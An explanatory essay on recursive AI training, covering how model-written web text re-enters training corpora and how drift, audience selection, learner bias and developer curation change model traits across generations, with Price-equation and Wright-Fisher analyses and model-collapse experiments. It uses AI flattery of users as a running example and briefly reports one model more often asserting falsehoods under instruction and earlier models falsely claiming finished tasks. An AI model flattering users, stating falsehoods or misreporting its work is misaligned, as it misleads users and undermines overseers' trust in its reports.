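# Drift, selection and developer curation in recursive AI training

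## What is recursive training, and what can change from one generation of models to the next?

Recursive training means training a language model on data that includes the output of earlier models. Language models learn from very large amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where people increasingly post model-written text. A new model's output in turn becomes training data for later models. A generation is one full cycle of writing text, publishing it, collecting it and training a new model on it. The corpus is the body of text from which a generation of models learns.

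This chain passes on facts, turns of phrase and tendencies, such as how readily a model admits a mistake or how often it flatters users. A tendency can become more or less common from one generation to the next without anyone deciding that it should.

### The loop

Suppose the owner of a dog-walking business asks a chatbot for an article on choosing a first dog. The article opens with the claim that anyone who takes this much care over the choice will make a wonderful dog owner. The claim seems harmless, so the business owner leaves it in and posts the article on the business's website.

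*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ranks web domains by how many well-linked domains link to them. The two lowest tiers, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, account for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. Such text can be produced with little human involvement, since an AI website builder can generate a whole site from a blog title and a one-sentence summary of each post (He and Govindan, 2026, *DeGenTWeb*).

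A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, then copies the article. The nonprofit Common Crawl releases a new scan of the web roughly once a month. Visokay and colleagues counted an average of 2.74 billion page captures per scan. Developers use this archive and also run their own crawlers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 lists both sources.

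Most captured text never reaches a model. In the open filtering pipeline that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested, blocklists remove some web addresses, rules throw out documents with odd lengths or heavy repetition, a language detector keeps only English, and a classifier scores quality. Only 5.5% of the captured pages came through. But these filters are designed to remove junk, and the dog article could pass because it is fluent and correctly punctuated. He and Govindan counted only pages that pass a quality filter built for training data, and still classed about a fifth of sites as mostly machine-written. Learned quality classifiers do no better at telling generated text from genuine text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), they scored some generated text above genuine text.

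Finally, a developer trains a new model on what remains. Claude Opus 5's corpus contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so one article about dogs changes almost nothing, but a million articles with the same sort of opening might change the model's behavior. The cycle can be quick. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives June 2026 as the models' knowledge cutoff, which leaves about three months between the newest web pages and the finished model.

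Model output can also reach a new model without passing through the web. Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and on synthetic data, which is text that models produce for training. Some of that text comes from models the company has never released commercially. No outside reader sees the synthetic text, and no crawler collects it, before another model trains on it.

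### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus, and picks up its knowledge of the world and its range of styles. The dog article enters at this stage. Developers can intervene here too. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained one version of a model without harmful documents, and others with reflections added to selected documents, either throughout pretraining or only in "midtraining", the final part of pretraining.

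Post-training comes afterwards and uses far less material, which the developer chooses more carefully. The model learns from example answers and from rewards for answers that people or other models rate highly. This turns a general text predictor into an assistant with a recognisable character.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, expect AI text on the web to matter for pretraining but probably not for post-training, which mostly uses newly generated data. That seems right about web text, but post-training can still be part of the loop because the new data can be model output, and the ratings used to set rewards may come from the same users whose tastes determine what spreads online.

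### Measuring values and targets

Model values are stable tendencies in what a model favours, says and does, and researchers measure them from its behaviour. To measure flattery, a researcher could give each model the same thousand essays of known quality, ask for comments, and count the replies that praise an essay more than it deserves. If the rate stays about the same when the researcher rewords the request and repeats the test, the tendency to flatter counts as a value, whether or not the model feels any warmth towards the essayist.

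The developer target is the set of values and behaviour that the developer intends the model to have. Developers usually write it in prose; Anthropic calls its document a constitution. To compare a model with its target, the developer has to turn the prose into tests, and every test is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. If the target allows unearned praise in 2% of replies and a test measures 9%, the model is seven percentage points above the target.

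Such changes do occur between one model and the next. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed standing instructions to assert falsehoods when little harm seemed likely. But it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Two measures of honesty therefore moved in opposite directions, and neither result shows what caused the change.

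### Four ways for flattery to spread

If a tenth of advice pages flatter their readers and the next model learns from 1,000 of those pages, chance alone will usually put the flattering share of that sample between 8% and 12%. The model then flatters at the rate it saw, and the next sample starts from that share. Drift is this random change in how common a trait is, caused only by learning from a finite sample. On average, it neither raises nor lowers the share. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, drift would hardly affect a trait as common as this one, but rare traits are still at risk.

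A model can also introduce learner bias, a consistent change that the model itself adds when it learns from text and writes new text. If models that learn from a corpus with 10% flattery reliably write 13%, flattery will increase with each generation even though nobody has preferred it. Drift, selection and curation don't account for this bias, but something like it appears in experiments. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight open models on a shared pool of one another's text, and all eight moved together towards a style with fewer words like "the" and "of".

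Selection can also happen after publication. Readers may share flattering pages more than plain ones, feeds may rank the flattering pages higher, and other sites may copy them. Flattery then makes up a larger fraction of the next corpus than it did of the models' output, even if every model reproduces its training data exactly. This is selection by spread, and it favors whatever gets a page shared, ranked higher or copied.

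Developer curation is the deliberate choice of what a model learns from or what earns it a reward. A developer can use it to reduce flattery, by filtering sycophantic pages out of the training data or by rewarding candid answers in post-training. But if users like flattery, a developer who rewards the answers they rate highly will unintentionally get more of it.

The literature makes these distinctions differently. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates drift from selection but counts ranking, verification and corpus filtering all as selection. Treating developer curation separately makes sense when the question is about developer targets, because a developer, unlike the reading public, has a target to steer by. Papers also often use "curation" for users' choices, which belong under selection by spread.

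The flattery example is invented, but a related trait, positive sentiment, already differs between websites with and without AI text. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites with AI-written or AI-assisted text had an average positive sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest. They connect the difference with models' known tendency to tell people what they want to hear. But a cheerful page doesn't necessarily flatter anyone, and a comparison of averages can't separate the forces that produced the difference.

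The best-known outcome of recursive training is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output first lose rare content (the "tails" of the distribution) and later lose quality. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), writing can stay grammatical and confident long after factual accuracy has begun to fall, so casual inspection won't catch the problem. In many experiments, keeping human text alongside the generated text prevents or slows the decline, but developers can only do this deliberately if they can tell the two apart. Liu and Han note in their review of earlier work that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different things.

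Collapse and a change in values are separate. In Liu and Han's experiment, the style of the eight models changed a great deal over five generations, but their output did not become repetitive. A model could likewise become more flattering without losing any variety, and a test for collapse would miss the change.

### How much of the web do models write?

In *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, Law (2025) reports the much-quoted figure that 74.2% of 900,000 new English webpages contained some AI text. Law's employer, the search-marketing company Ahrefs, ran its own detector on pages it first crawled in April 2025. The detector classed only 2.5% of them as purely AI-written, 71.7% as a mix of human and AI text, and 25.8% as purely human. Ahrefs was about to sell the detector, and Law gives no error rates for it.

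A newer and more independent estimate is much lower. Visokay and colleagues, a team of university researchers, analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl scans and corrected for their detectors' errors. They estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

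Other estimates differ mainly in what they count. For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues sampled English pages, including old ones. Dolezal and colleagues looked only at newly published websites, and He and Govindan looked at whole sites. The firm Graphite counted new articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

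| Source | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with some AI text | August 2026 | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with some AI text | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with significant signs of AI | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | over a third |
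| He and Govindan | Sites with mostly machine-written prose | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted | mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Axios | New articles, AI-generated | since late 2024 | about half |
| Law | New English pages with any AI text | April 2025 | 74.2% |

The two English figures for summer 2026 differ threefold, even though both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the same open detector, Open Pangram. Part of the gap comes from correcting for pages the detector missed. On one benchmark, it caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text, and at that rate Pew's 10% would become about 14%. The rest of the gap probably comes from different thresholds and from the pages each team excluded. Visokay and colleagues, for example, dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Their figure is the better founded of the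 two, but the gap shows how much these estimates depend on such choices.

Detectors flag some human-written text and miss some AI text. Visokay and colleagues ran theirs on pages from before 2022, when the web held almost no AI text, and it still flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. On a test set in other languages, it caught only 36% of the machine-written texts, so their estimate for non-English pages (17.0%) depends heavily on the correction. He and Govindan's system flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because detectors tend to mistake passages that models have memorised for model output. He and Govindan treat their figure as a lower bound because cheap detectors miss text from the newest models. In the methodology for its study, Pew Research Center warns against treating the result for any single page as definitive. It also reports that only 10% to 15% of pages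 carry a publication date, so the "over a third" figure applies only to dated pages.

Even an exact count of AI text on the web would not give its share of a training corpus, because developers filter out most pages, weight the rest, and add synthetic data separately. Most of these studies also count a page as AI text if a person wrote it and a model lightly edited it, although such a page may carry little of the model's tendencies. Models already train partly on public text that earlier models wrote, and this share is growing, but outsiders can't tell how large it is for any particular model.

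### Culture as an optimizer

Much of the thinking about where this loop might take model values draws on comparisons between AI training and human evolution. Evolution selected human genes for reproduction, yet people use contraception, which some writers take as a warning that training on one criterion can produce a mind that pursues another. Some of them also treat culture as an optimizer, separate from both genes and individual learning. Beliefs and customs spread when people teach and copy them, and the ones that spread best need not help anyone's genes. A rule of celibacy, for example, can last for centuries among people who have no children. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, describes culture as information that people acquire from one another and that affects their behaviour, and argues that machines now take part in its variation, transmission and selection.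 It conjectures that, as machines learn from machine-generated content, selection among that content could become a main driver of cultural evolution. Models that learn from one another's text might then acquire a cultural optimizer, a process that consistently pushes transmitted traits towards a criterion of its own, with effects that add up over generations. Writers disagree about whether culture was such an optimizer in human history, let alone whether it could be one for models. For the dog article, the criterion would be whatever gets a page copied, and neither the owner of the business nor the developer of the chatbot would have chosen it.

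## How can the change in one generation be divided among the different forces?

A fall of five percentage points in flattery from one model to the next can be the net result of larger changes in opposite directions. Readers may have increased flattery while the developer reduced it by more. Researchers who study human culture have worked for decades on how to separate such effects, and much of their method applies to recursive training.

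### Four forces from the study of human culture

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) distinguished four forces that change a culture: cultural drift, guided variation, biased transmission and natural selection. Each has a counterpart in recursive training, though some of the matches are only approximate.

Cultural drift is change caused by chance in who learns what. A village with three potters can lose a pattern because the only potter who knows it dies before teaching it to anyone. Drift in recursive training is fairly similar, with a sample of texts instead of teachers. But villagers each draw their own small sample, while a developer draws one enormous sample for a model that millions of people may use, so accidents in the sample are rarer but affect every user.

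In guided variation, people change what they have learned before they pass it on. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* describes this as modifying acquired information according to one's own cognitive biases. A farmer might learn a planting date from a parent, try a week earlier, get a better harvest and teach the new date. Learner bias is the nearest match, because the change happens inside the learner, but pretraining has no equivalent to the farmer testing the new date against the harvest. The rewards in post-training are closer to such a test, but the developer sets them, so the testing part of guided variation belongs under developer curation.

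Biased transmission means that people prefer to copy some things over others. They may like the content, copy people with prestige, or follow the majority. This category is too broad for recursive training because it covers both the reader who shares a flattering page and the developer who filters it out. Human learners also usually choose what they copy, while a language model doesn't choose its pretraining corpus.

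Natural selection acts on a trait through what happens to its carriers. If a belief leads people to have more children, or to become teachers, it will spread even if nobody finds it especially attractive. Models are also carriers, and a model with millions of users produces more of the next training corpus than one with few. If flattery attracts users, it can therefore spread even when readers share flattering and plain pages equally often. This spread through users is still selection by spread, but a developer who withdraws a model because of its flattery is curating.

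Schools of cultural evolution disagree about which forces matter most. According to *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026), cultural attraction theory emphasises how people transform what they learn, while the tradition Boyd and Richerson founded puts more weight on selection. The disagreement has been hard to settle with data. Twenty years after their first book, Richerson and Boyd wrote in *Not By Genes Alone* (2005) that the quantitative roles of the forces in concrete cases were "scarcely known", and that they had mostly resorted to examples where one process arguably dominates.

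### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation that splits any change in an average into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

To apply it to flattery, start with all the texts that one model writes and call them the parents.

- $z$ is the trait of a parent text: 1 if it flatters and 0 if it doesn't. The average, $\bar{z}$, is then the share of texts that flatter, and $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in that share by the next generation.
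- $w$ is the text's fitness, meaning the number of copies it contributes to the corpus that the next model learns from. Its average is $\bar{w}$.
- $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent text and its offspring, the texts that the next model writes on the strength of those copies. If 5% of a flattering text's offspring are blunt, its $\Delta z$ is −0.05.
- $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$ is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when flattering texts leave more copies than plain ones and negative when they leave fewer.
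- $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ is the average of $w$ times $\Delta z$ over all parent texts, so changes in much-copied texts count for more.

The covariance term therefore covers differential copying, and the other, usually called the transmission term, covers change during copying. The equation comes from subtracting the old average from the new one and regrouping. If type $i$ makes up a fraction $q_i$ of the parents, the old average is $\sum q_i z_i$ and the new one is $\sum q_i (w_i/\bar{w})(z_i + \Delta z_i)$.

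The Price equation follows from definitions alone, so it can't be wrong, but some critics think it can't be informative either. They compare it to the footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020) replies in *Price's equation made clear* that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. In Gardner's view, the equation defines selection and doesn't predict anything. It also can't be run forward without further assumptions, because it doesn't determine next year's values of $w$.

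Biologists usually assign each offspring to its parents, but a model's answer may draw on thousands of texts. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) allows for this by letting a descendant have several ancestors, each of which gets a fraction of the credit. *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (El Mouden, André and colleagues, 2014) develops a cultural version of the equation, in which fitness measures how much a person influences what others learn rather than how many children they have. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, each text's fraction would be very hard to measure. A cruder method is to count copies in the corpus and then compare how often flattery appears there with how often it appears in the trained model's answers.

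### A worked example

In an invented example, a model writes 100 texts, of which 20 flatter the reader and 80 are plain. Readers and feeds copy the flattering ones 1.5 times as often, so there are 30 flattering copies for every 80 plain ones, and the flattering share rises from 20% to 27.3%. The developer's filter then removes half of the flattering copies and no plain ones, which leaves 15 flattering copies out of 95, or 15.8%. Finally, a slight learner bias makes the next model render 5% of the remaining flattering texts as plain ones, which lowers the share to 15.0%.

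Drift adds random error. If the model learns from only 1,000 texts, the share of flattering texts in its sample will typically differ from 15.8% by $\sqrt{0.158 \times 0.842 / 1000}$, or about 1.2 percentage points. In a single run, this error is larger than the 0.8 points that learner bias contributes.

If drift is left out, the Price equation reproduces the total change. A plain text has a fitness of 1 and a flattering text has a fitness of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so average fitness is 0.95. The covariance is −0.04, and dividing it by 0.95 gives −4.2 points. The transmission term is −0.8 points, and the two terms add up to the fall in the share of flattering texts from 20% to 15%.

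But the −4.2 points combine a rise of 7.3 points from the audience with a fall of 11.5 from the developer. An indifferent audience and a developer who removed a quarter of the flattering texts would produce the same figure. The equation uses only the final number of copies, so the result is the same whether nobody shared a text or a filter deleted it. Separating the two effects requires measuring the share of flattering texts after publication and again after filtering. Outsiders can attempt the first measurement on the public web, but normally only the developer can make the second.

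Chance also affects the covariance term. If a celebrity happens to link to a few flattering pages, those pages will leave more copies, and the covariance will rise even if readers have no preference for flattery. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, makes this point about the equation in general. Gardner avoids the problem by defining fitness as the expected number of copies, averaged over all possible outcomes. This works in theory, but a single history of the web provides only one outcome to average over.

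### Why the order of the steps matters

The change credited to each force depends on the order in which the forces act. Suppose the developer filters the model's output before publication, and the audience then copies what is left. Filtering lowers the share from 20% to 11.1%, and copying raises it to 15.8%. The final share is the same as before, but the audience now accounts for a rise of only 4.7 points.

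| Change in flattering share (points) | Audience, developer, learner | Developer, audience, learner | Learner, audience, developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | +7.3 | +4.7 | +7.0 |
| Developer | −11.5 | −8.9 | −11.1 |
| Learner bias | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Final share | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Even with the order of events fixed, the total can be divided exactly in more than one way. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version of the Price equation that averages $\Delta z$ over all parents without weighting them by copies. With the flattery numbers, that version gives −4.0 points for differential copying and −1.0 for change during copying, instead of −4.2 and −0.8.

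One partial fix is to work with odds instead of percentages. The odds of a text being flattering start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. The audience multiplies them by 1.5 and the developer by 0.5, and these factors are the same whichever step comes first. Learner bias doesn't fit as neatly, because turning 5% of flattering texts into blunt ones changes the odds by a slightly different factor at each starting share.

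For most practical purposes it is better to ask what would have happened without a particular force. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, argues that such splits are pure algebra and have a causal meaning only when someone chooses a comparison of this kind. Without the filter, the example would have ended at 25.9% flattery, so the filter lowered the result by 10.9 points. Without the audience's preference it would have ended at 10.6%, so the audience raised the result by 4.4 points. Learner bias lowered it by 0.8 points. These three effects add up to −7.3 points, although the share fell by only 5 points. Each effect is meaningful on its own, but they aren't parts of one total. Economists use the same algebra to divide a wage gap between education and discrimination, and Frank notes that they have argued for decades about which group to take as the reference.

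### Rerunning history

AI researchers can repeat a run from the same starting point, which students of human culture mostly can't do. Drift sends repeated runs in different directions, so the spread between them grows but their average stays near the starting value, whereas a directed force moves the average. In the example, a learner bias of 0.8 points would be hard to distinguish from the 1.2-point random error of a single run. The average of 20 runs has an error of only about 0.26 points, so a shift of 0.8 would stand out.

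Each run needs a separate sample of text. If all the runs learn from one corpus, a chance feature of that corpus will move every model the same way, and the effect will look like that of a directed force. Liu and Han's eight models moved together, but they shared a pool of text, so their agreement alone can't rule this out.

A quality filter needs a different control because it shrinks the corpus as well as changing its contents, and a smaller corpus can change a model by itself. To separate the two effects, a researcher can train a second model on the same corpus with an equal number of texts removed at random. In the example, the developer removes 15 of every 110 copies. Removing 15 at random would take out about four flattering ones and leave the flattering share at 27.3% on average, so any consistent difference between the two models comes from which texts the quality filter removes.

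### Random copying as the null hypothesis

Nobody can rerun the public web, so researchers studying records of this kind ask whether random copying alone could have produced them. In *Random drift and culture change*, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) used a simple neutral model, in which no variant has an advantage. At each step, every individual copies someone chosen at random from the step before, except for a small fraction who invent something new. This produces a few very popular variants and many rare ones. First names in a 1990 US census sample of 6.3 million people followed the same kind of curve. The model also predicted that the slope of the curve would differ by 0.13 between female and male names, and separate records of baby names gave a difference of 0.14.

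The match is impressive, but it doesn't show that parents choose names at random. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) followed names through time and concluded that deterministic forces governed their rise and fall almost entirely, even though the overall distribution looked like the result of drift. A model that reproduces a pattern shows only that its mechanism can produce that pattern, and other mechanisms may produce it too (Jansson, 2026, *Modelling cultural evolution*).

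Turnover, the rate at which new items enter a list of the most popular ones, is a more demanding test. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (Bentley, Vidiella et al., 2026) applied it to abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. Under neutral copying, the number of newcomers should grow with the length of the list raised to the power 0.86. The paper reports an exponent of 1.15 before 2023 and 0.97 in 2023–2024, when turnover itself rose sharply. Both exponents are above the neutral value, which suggests that writers favour words that are already common. The rise in turnover coincides with the spread of chatbots, but it could also reflect a change of subject, because many abstracts since 2023 have been about language models.

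### Verbs under selection

The best-developed tests use changes over time. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, took 36 English verbs with two competing past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", and tracked more than 700,000 uses in American texts from 1810 to 2009. A smooth S-shaped rise is not enough to show selection, because drift can produce one when researchers group the data into long periods. The team therefore used the Frequency Increment Test, which rescales each change in a form's share:

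$$Y_i = \frac{v_i - v_{i-1}}{\sqrt{2\,v_{i-1}(1 - v_{i-1})(t_i - t_{i-1})}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the share at time $t_i$. The denominator is larger when the share is near one half or the time gap is long, because drift is expected to cause larger changes in those cases. Under drift alone, the rescaled changes should average zero, and an ordinary t-test checks whether they do.

Ahern and colleagues could reject drift for six of the 36 verbs. In four of those six, the irregular form gained on the regular one ("dove" on "dived", "woke" on "waked", "lit" on "lighted" and "snuck" on "sneaked"), although linguists generally expect irregular verbs to become regular.

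Later analyses support the overall picture more than the particular list of verbs. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with different ways of grouping the years. Most groupings again gave between three and seven verbs under selection, but often different ones. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" appeared in most of them. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) used a more accurate approximation of random copying and identified ten verbs as most likely under selection, including "burn" and "spill", for which Ahern and colleagues had been unable to reject drift. Failing to reject drift is therefore weak evidence that drift was the cause, especially in a short series. The series from recursive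 training are still very short, because there have been only a few generations of models since chatbots became popular.

### How learner bias can pass for selection

Rejecting drift shows that something pushed the trait in one direction but doesn't identify the cause. Guerrero Montero and colleagues estimate a selection strength, $s$, which is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change each generation. They say it includes every cause of systematic change, whether social, cognitive or internal to the language. In the flattery example, learner bias lowers the share from 15.8% to 15.0%. An audience that copied flattering texts 0.94 times as often as plain ones would lower it by the same amount. Someone with only the two percentages would estimate the same $s$ in both cases, and might well conclude that readers had grown tired of flattery even if learner bias had caused the decline.

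Comparing groups of cases can narrow down the cause of a change. Guerrero Montero and colleagues compared 19 verbs whose base form ends in "d" or "t" with 34 that end in other sounds. For verbs like "bet", the regular past tense "betted" repeats a consonant, which the irregular "bet" avoids. They found that the advantage of avoiding this repetition tended to outweigh the general pull towards regular forms. Ease of pronunciation is a likely cause, but the comparison doesn't show where it acts. Speakers might shorten the word, which would resemble learner bias, or they might hear both forms and prefer to copy the shorter one.

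Researchers can test a language model directly for learner bias by training it on a corpus with a known share of flattery, skipping publication and filtering, and measuring how often the model flatters. If the rate is consistently lower than the corpus's share across repeated runs on fresh samples, the cause is learner bias, because no reader or filter has acted on the output.

The timing of a change can help identify curation. Guerrero Montero and colleagues also studied Spanish words affected by official spelling reforms in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Their method located the dates of the reforms with good accuracy from word counts alone. A developer that changed its filter on a known date could look for a similar break in how often its models flatter users. The inference would be less secure than with Spanish spelling because developers usually change many other things between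 models.

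## What does random sampling do to model values over many generations?

Drift would occur even if every model reproduced its training data perfectly. Population geneticists worked out most of the mathematics of drift around 1930, and their results apply to recursive training almost unchanged.

### The Wright–Fisher model

In the model named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, each generation of a population is a random sample of the one before. The counterpart here is a corpus of $N$ independent texts, of which a share $x$ flatters the reader. A model learns that share exactly and writes $N$ new texts, each of which flatters with probability $x$. These texts replace the whole corpus, and the next model learns from them. The number of flattering texts, $K$, behaves like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin:

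$$x_{t+1} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{E}[x_{t+1}] = x_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x_{t+1}) = \frac{x_t(1-x_t)}{N}$$

If each of 200 sampled texts has a 10% chance of being flattering, the expected number of flattering texts is 20, but the actual number will typically be about four higher or lower. The share therefore moves by about 2 percentage points, and nothing pulls it back towards 10%.

Random sampling does not change the expected share of a value. If many lineages (chains of models, each trained on the text of the one before) all start with a value at a 10% share, their average share will still be 10% after a thousand generations.

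Variety shrinks all the same. A convenient measure is the chance that two randomly chosen texts differ in the trait, $H = 2x(1-x)$, which starts at 18%. Random movement leaves the expected value of $x$ alone but raises the expected value of $x^2$ by the variance, so the expected value of $x(1-x)$ falls by a factor of $1 - 1/N$ each generation:

$$\mathrm{E}[H_t] = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^t$$

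For 200 texts, $H$ halves in about 138 generations.

The share of flattery in any single lineage drifts, and after ten generations it is typically 6.6 points away from 10%. A share that reaches 0% or 100% stays there, because no text of the other kind remains to learn from. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that every lineage of this kind eventually reaches 0% or 100%. The average across lineages must still be 10%, so one lineage in ten ends with only flattery and the other nine end with none.

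The size of the sample changes the speed of all this but not the final odds:

| Disposition that starts at 10% | 200 texts | 1,000,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in one generation | 2.1 points | 0.03 points |
| Typical distance from 10% after ten generations | 6.6 points | 0.09 points |
| Generations until variety halves | 138 | about 693,000 |
| Average generations until 0% or 100% | about 130 | about 650,000 |
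| Chance of ending at 100% | 10% | 10% |

The average time to reach an extreme is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the starting distribution, another measure of its variety. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) apply this rule to the public stock of human text, which they estimate at roughly a quadrillion tokens. They conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

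### When only part of the corpus changes

Real corpora don't turn over completely. In the first theorem of Riis, a fraction $\alpha$ of the corpus gives way each generation to $M$ tokens that the current model generates independently. If $\mu_t$ is the share of some minority form and $K_t$ is its count in the new batch, then

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\mu_t + \alpha\frac{K_t}{M}$$

$$\mathrm{E}[\mu_{t+1}] = \mu_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\mu_{t+1}) = \frac{\alpha^2\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{M}$$

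The retained part adds no randomness, and the error in the new part is multiplied by $\alpha$, so the variance is multiplied by $\alpha^2$. When $\alpha = 1$, the process is exactly Wright–Fisher drift. The same arithmetic works for independent texts as for tokens. If 200 new texts make up a quarter of the corpus, the typical change in a disposition found in 10% of texts is about 0.5 points, compared with 2.1 points if they make up the whole corpus.

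The chance that a new batch of $M$ texts contains no example of a disposition with share $\mu_t$ is $(1-\mu_t)^M$. For a batch of 200, that chance is less than one in a billion if the disposition's share is 10%, and 82% if its share is 0.1%. If the batch replaces the whole corpus, a disposition missing from it is lost permanently. If the batch replaces only a quarter of the corpus, the share falls from 0.1% to 0.075%, and the disposition may appear in the next batch.

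### Common and rare traits in large corpora

Random sampling has little effect on common traits when the corpus is large. In the table's million-text column, the change is 0.03 points per generation, which is far too small for a developer's tests to detect. Real corpora contain many more than a million texts, so the change should be even smaller.

For rare traits, survival depends on how many texts contain the trait rather than on its share of the corpus. Suresh and colleagues' bounds make this fairly precise. Under full replacement, a trait that appears in one text has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation and an 84% chance of vanishing within ten. The chance of vanishing within ten generations falls to about 18% for a trait in ten texts and below one in a million for a trait in a hundred. These figures are nearly the same whether the corpus has a million texts or a billion.

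All of this assumes that texts are independent, which they are not. Suppose a million pages come from 1,000 websites, each of which used a single prompt to generate 1,000 pages, and either all the pages on a site flatter or none do. The corpus then holds only 1,000 independent samples of flattery. The typical change rises from 0.03 points per generation to 0.95, or about 3 points over ten generations, which a developer could notice. Riis similarly notes that word frequencies in one long text can misrepresent the process that generated it, so the theory applies to a large collection of separate documents. Schaeffer and colleagues' figure of trillions of models depends on treating every token as a separate sample, so it is much too reassuring about traits that whole documents or websites share.

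### The 2024 collapse experiment

Most of the public worry about recursive training goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the trained model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations, in five separate runs.

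The study measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly. Training on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. In lineages that kept none of the original data, training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. The increase was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data. Without any original data, the generated text also degraded badly. The first model continued a passage on medieval church towers with text about revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

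Shumailov and colleagues name finite sampling as the main cause and add two others, the limits of what a network can represent and the limits of the training procedure. Their language experiment can't separate the three causes. It also generated text by beam search, which compares several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable ones. This pushes every generation toward probable text, whereas drift has no consistent direction. The experiment therefore shows that this loop damages a model, but it gives little evidence of how much of the damage is due to drift.

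*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) offers a cleaner test. Its simplest models predict each word from the previous two and generate text by sampling words at exactly the probabilities they have learned. Each generation trained on 30,000 tokens, starting with text from a book by Darwin or Melville. After twelve generations trained only on their own output, these models had lost about four in five of their rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent). A Wright–Fisher calculation from the original word counts, with nothing fitted to the results, predicted the share of surviving rare words to within 0.03 in every generation, for both books and every mix of real and generated text.

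The same calculation was much less accurate for OPT-125m. It predicted that 33% of rare words would survive ten generations of purely synthetic training, but 59% did. Each generation in this test started again from the original pretrained model, so Le suspected that the pretrained weights were resupplying words that the corpus had lost. A further test supports this. It used research abstracts written after OPT's pretraining, and 30% of the training text was real. Lineages in which each model started from its predecessor's weights did considerably worse on rare words than lineages that restarted from the pretrained model, and they were still getting worse when the experiment ended.

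### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when generated text is added to the existing corpus instead of replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Test error rose from generation to generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data. Because adding data also makes the dataset larger, they ran a control in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only synthetic text. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so dataset size alone does not explain the benefit.

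Their other experiments gave mostly similar results. For a model that generates the shapes of molecules, accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds. For a model that generates faces, the error still rose slowly with accumulation, and the images kept the main features of the data but lost some of the rare ones, such as glasses and accessories.

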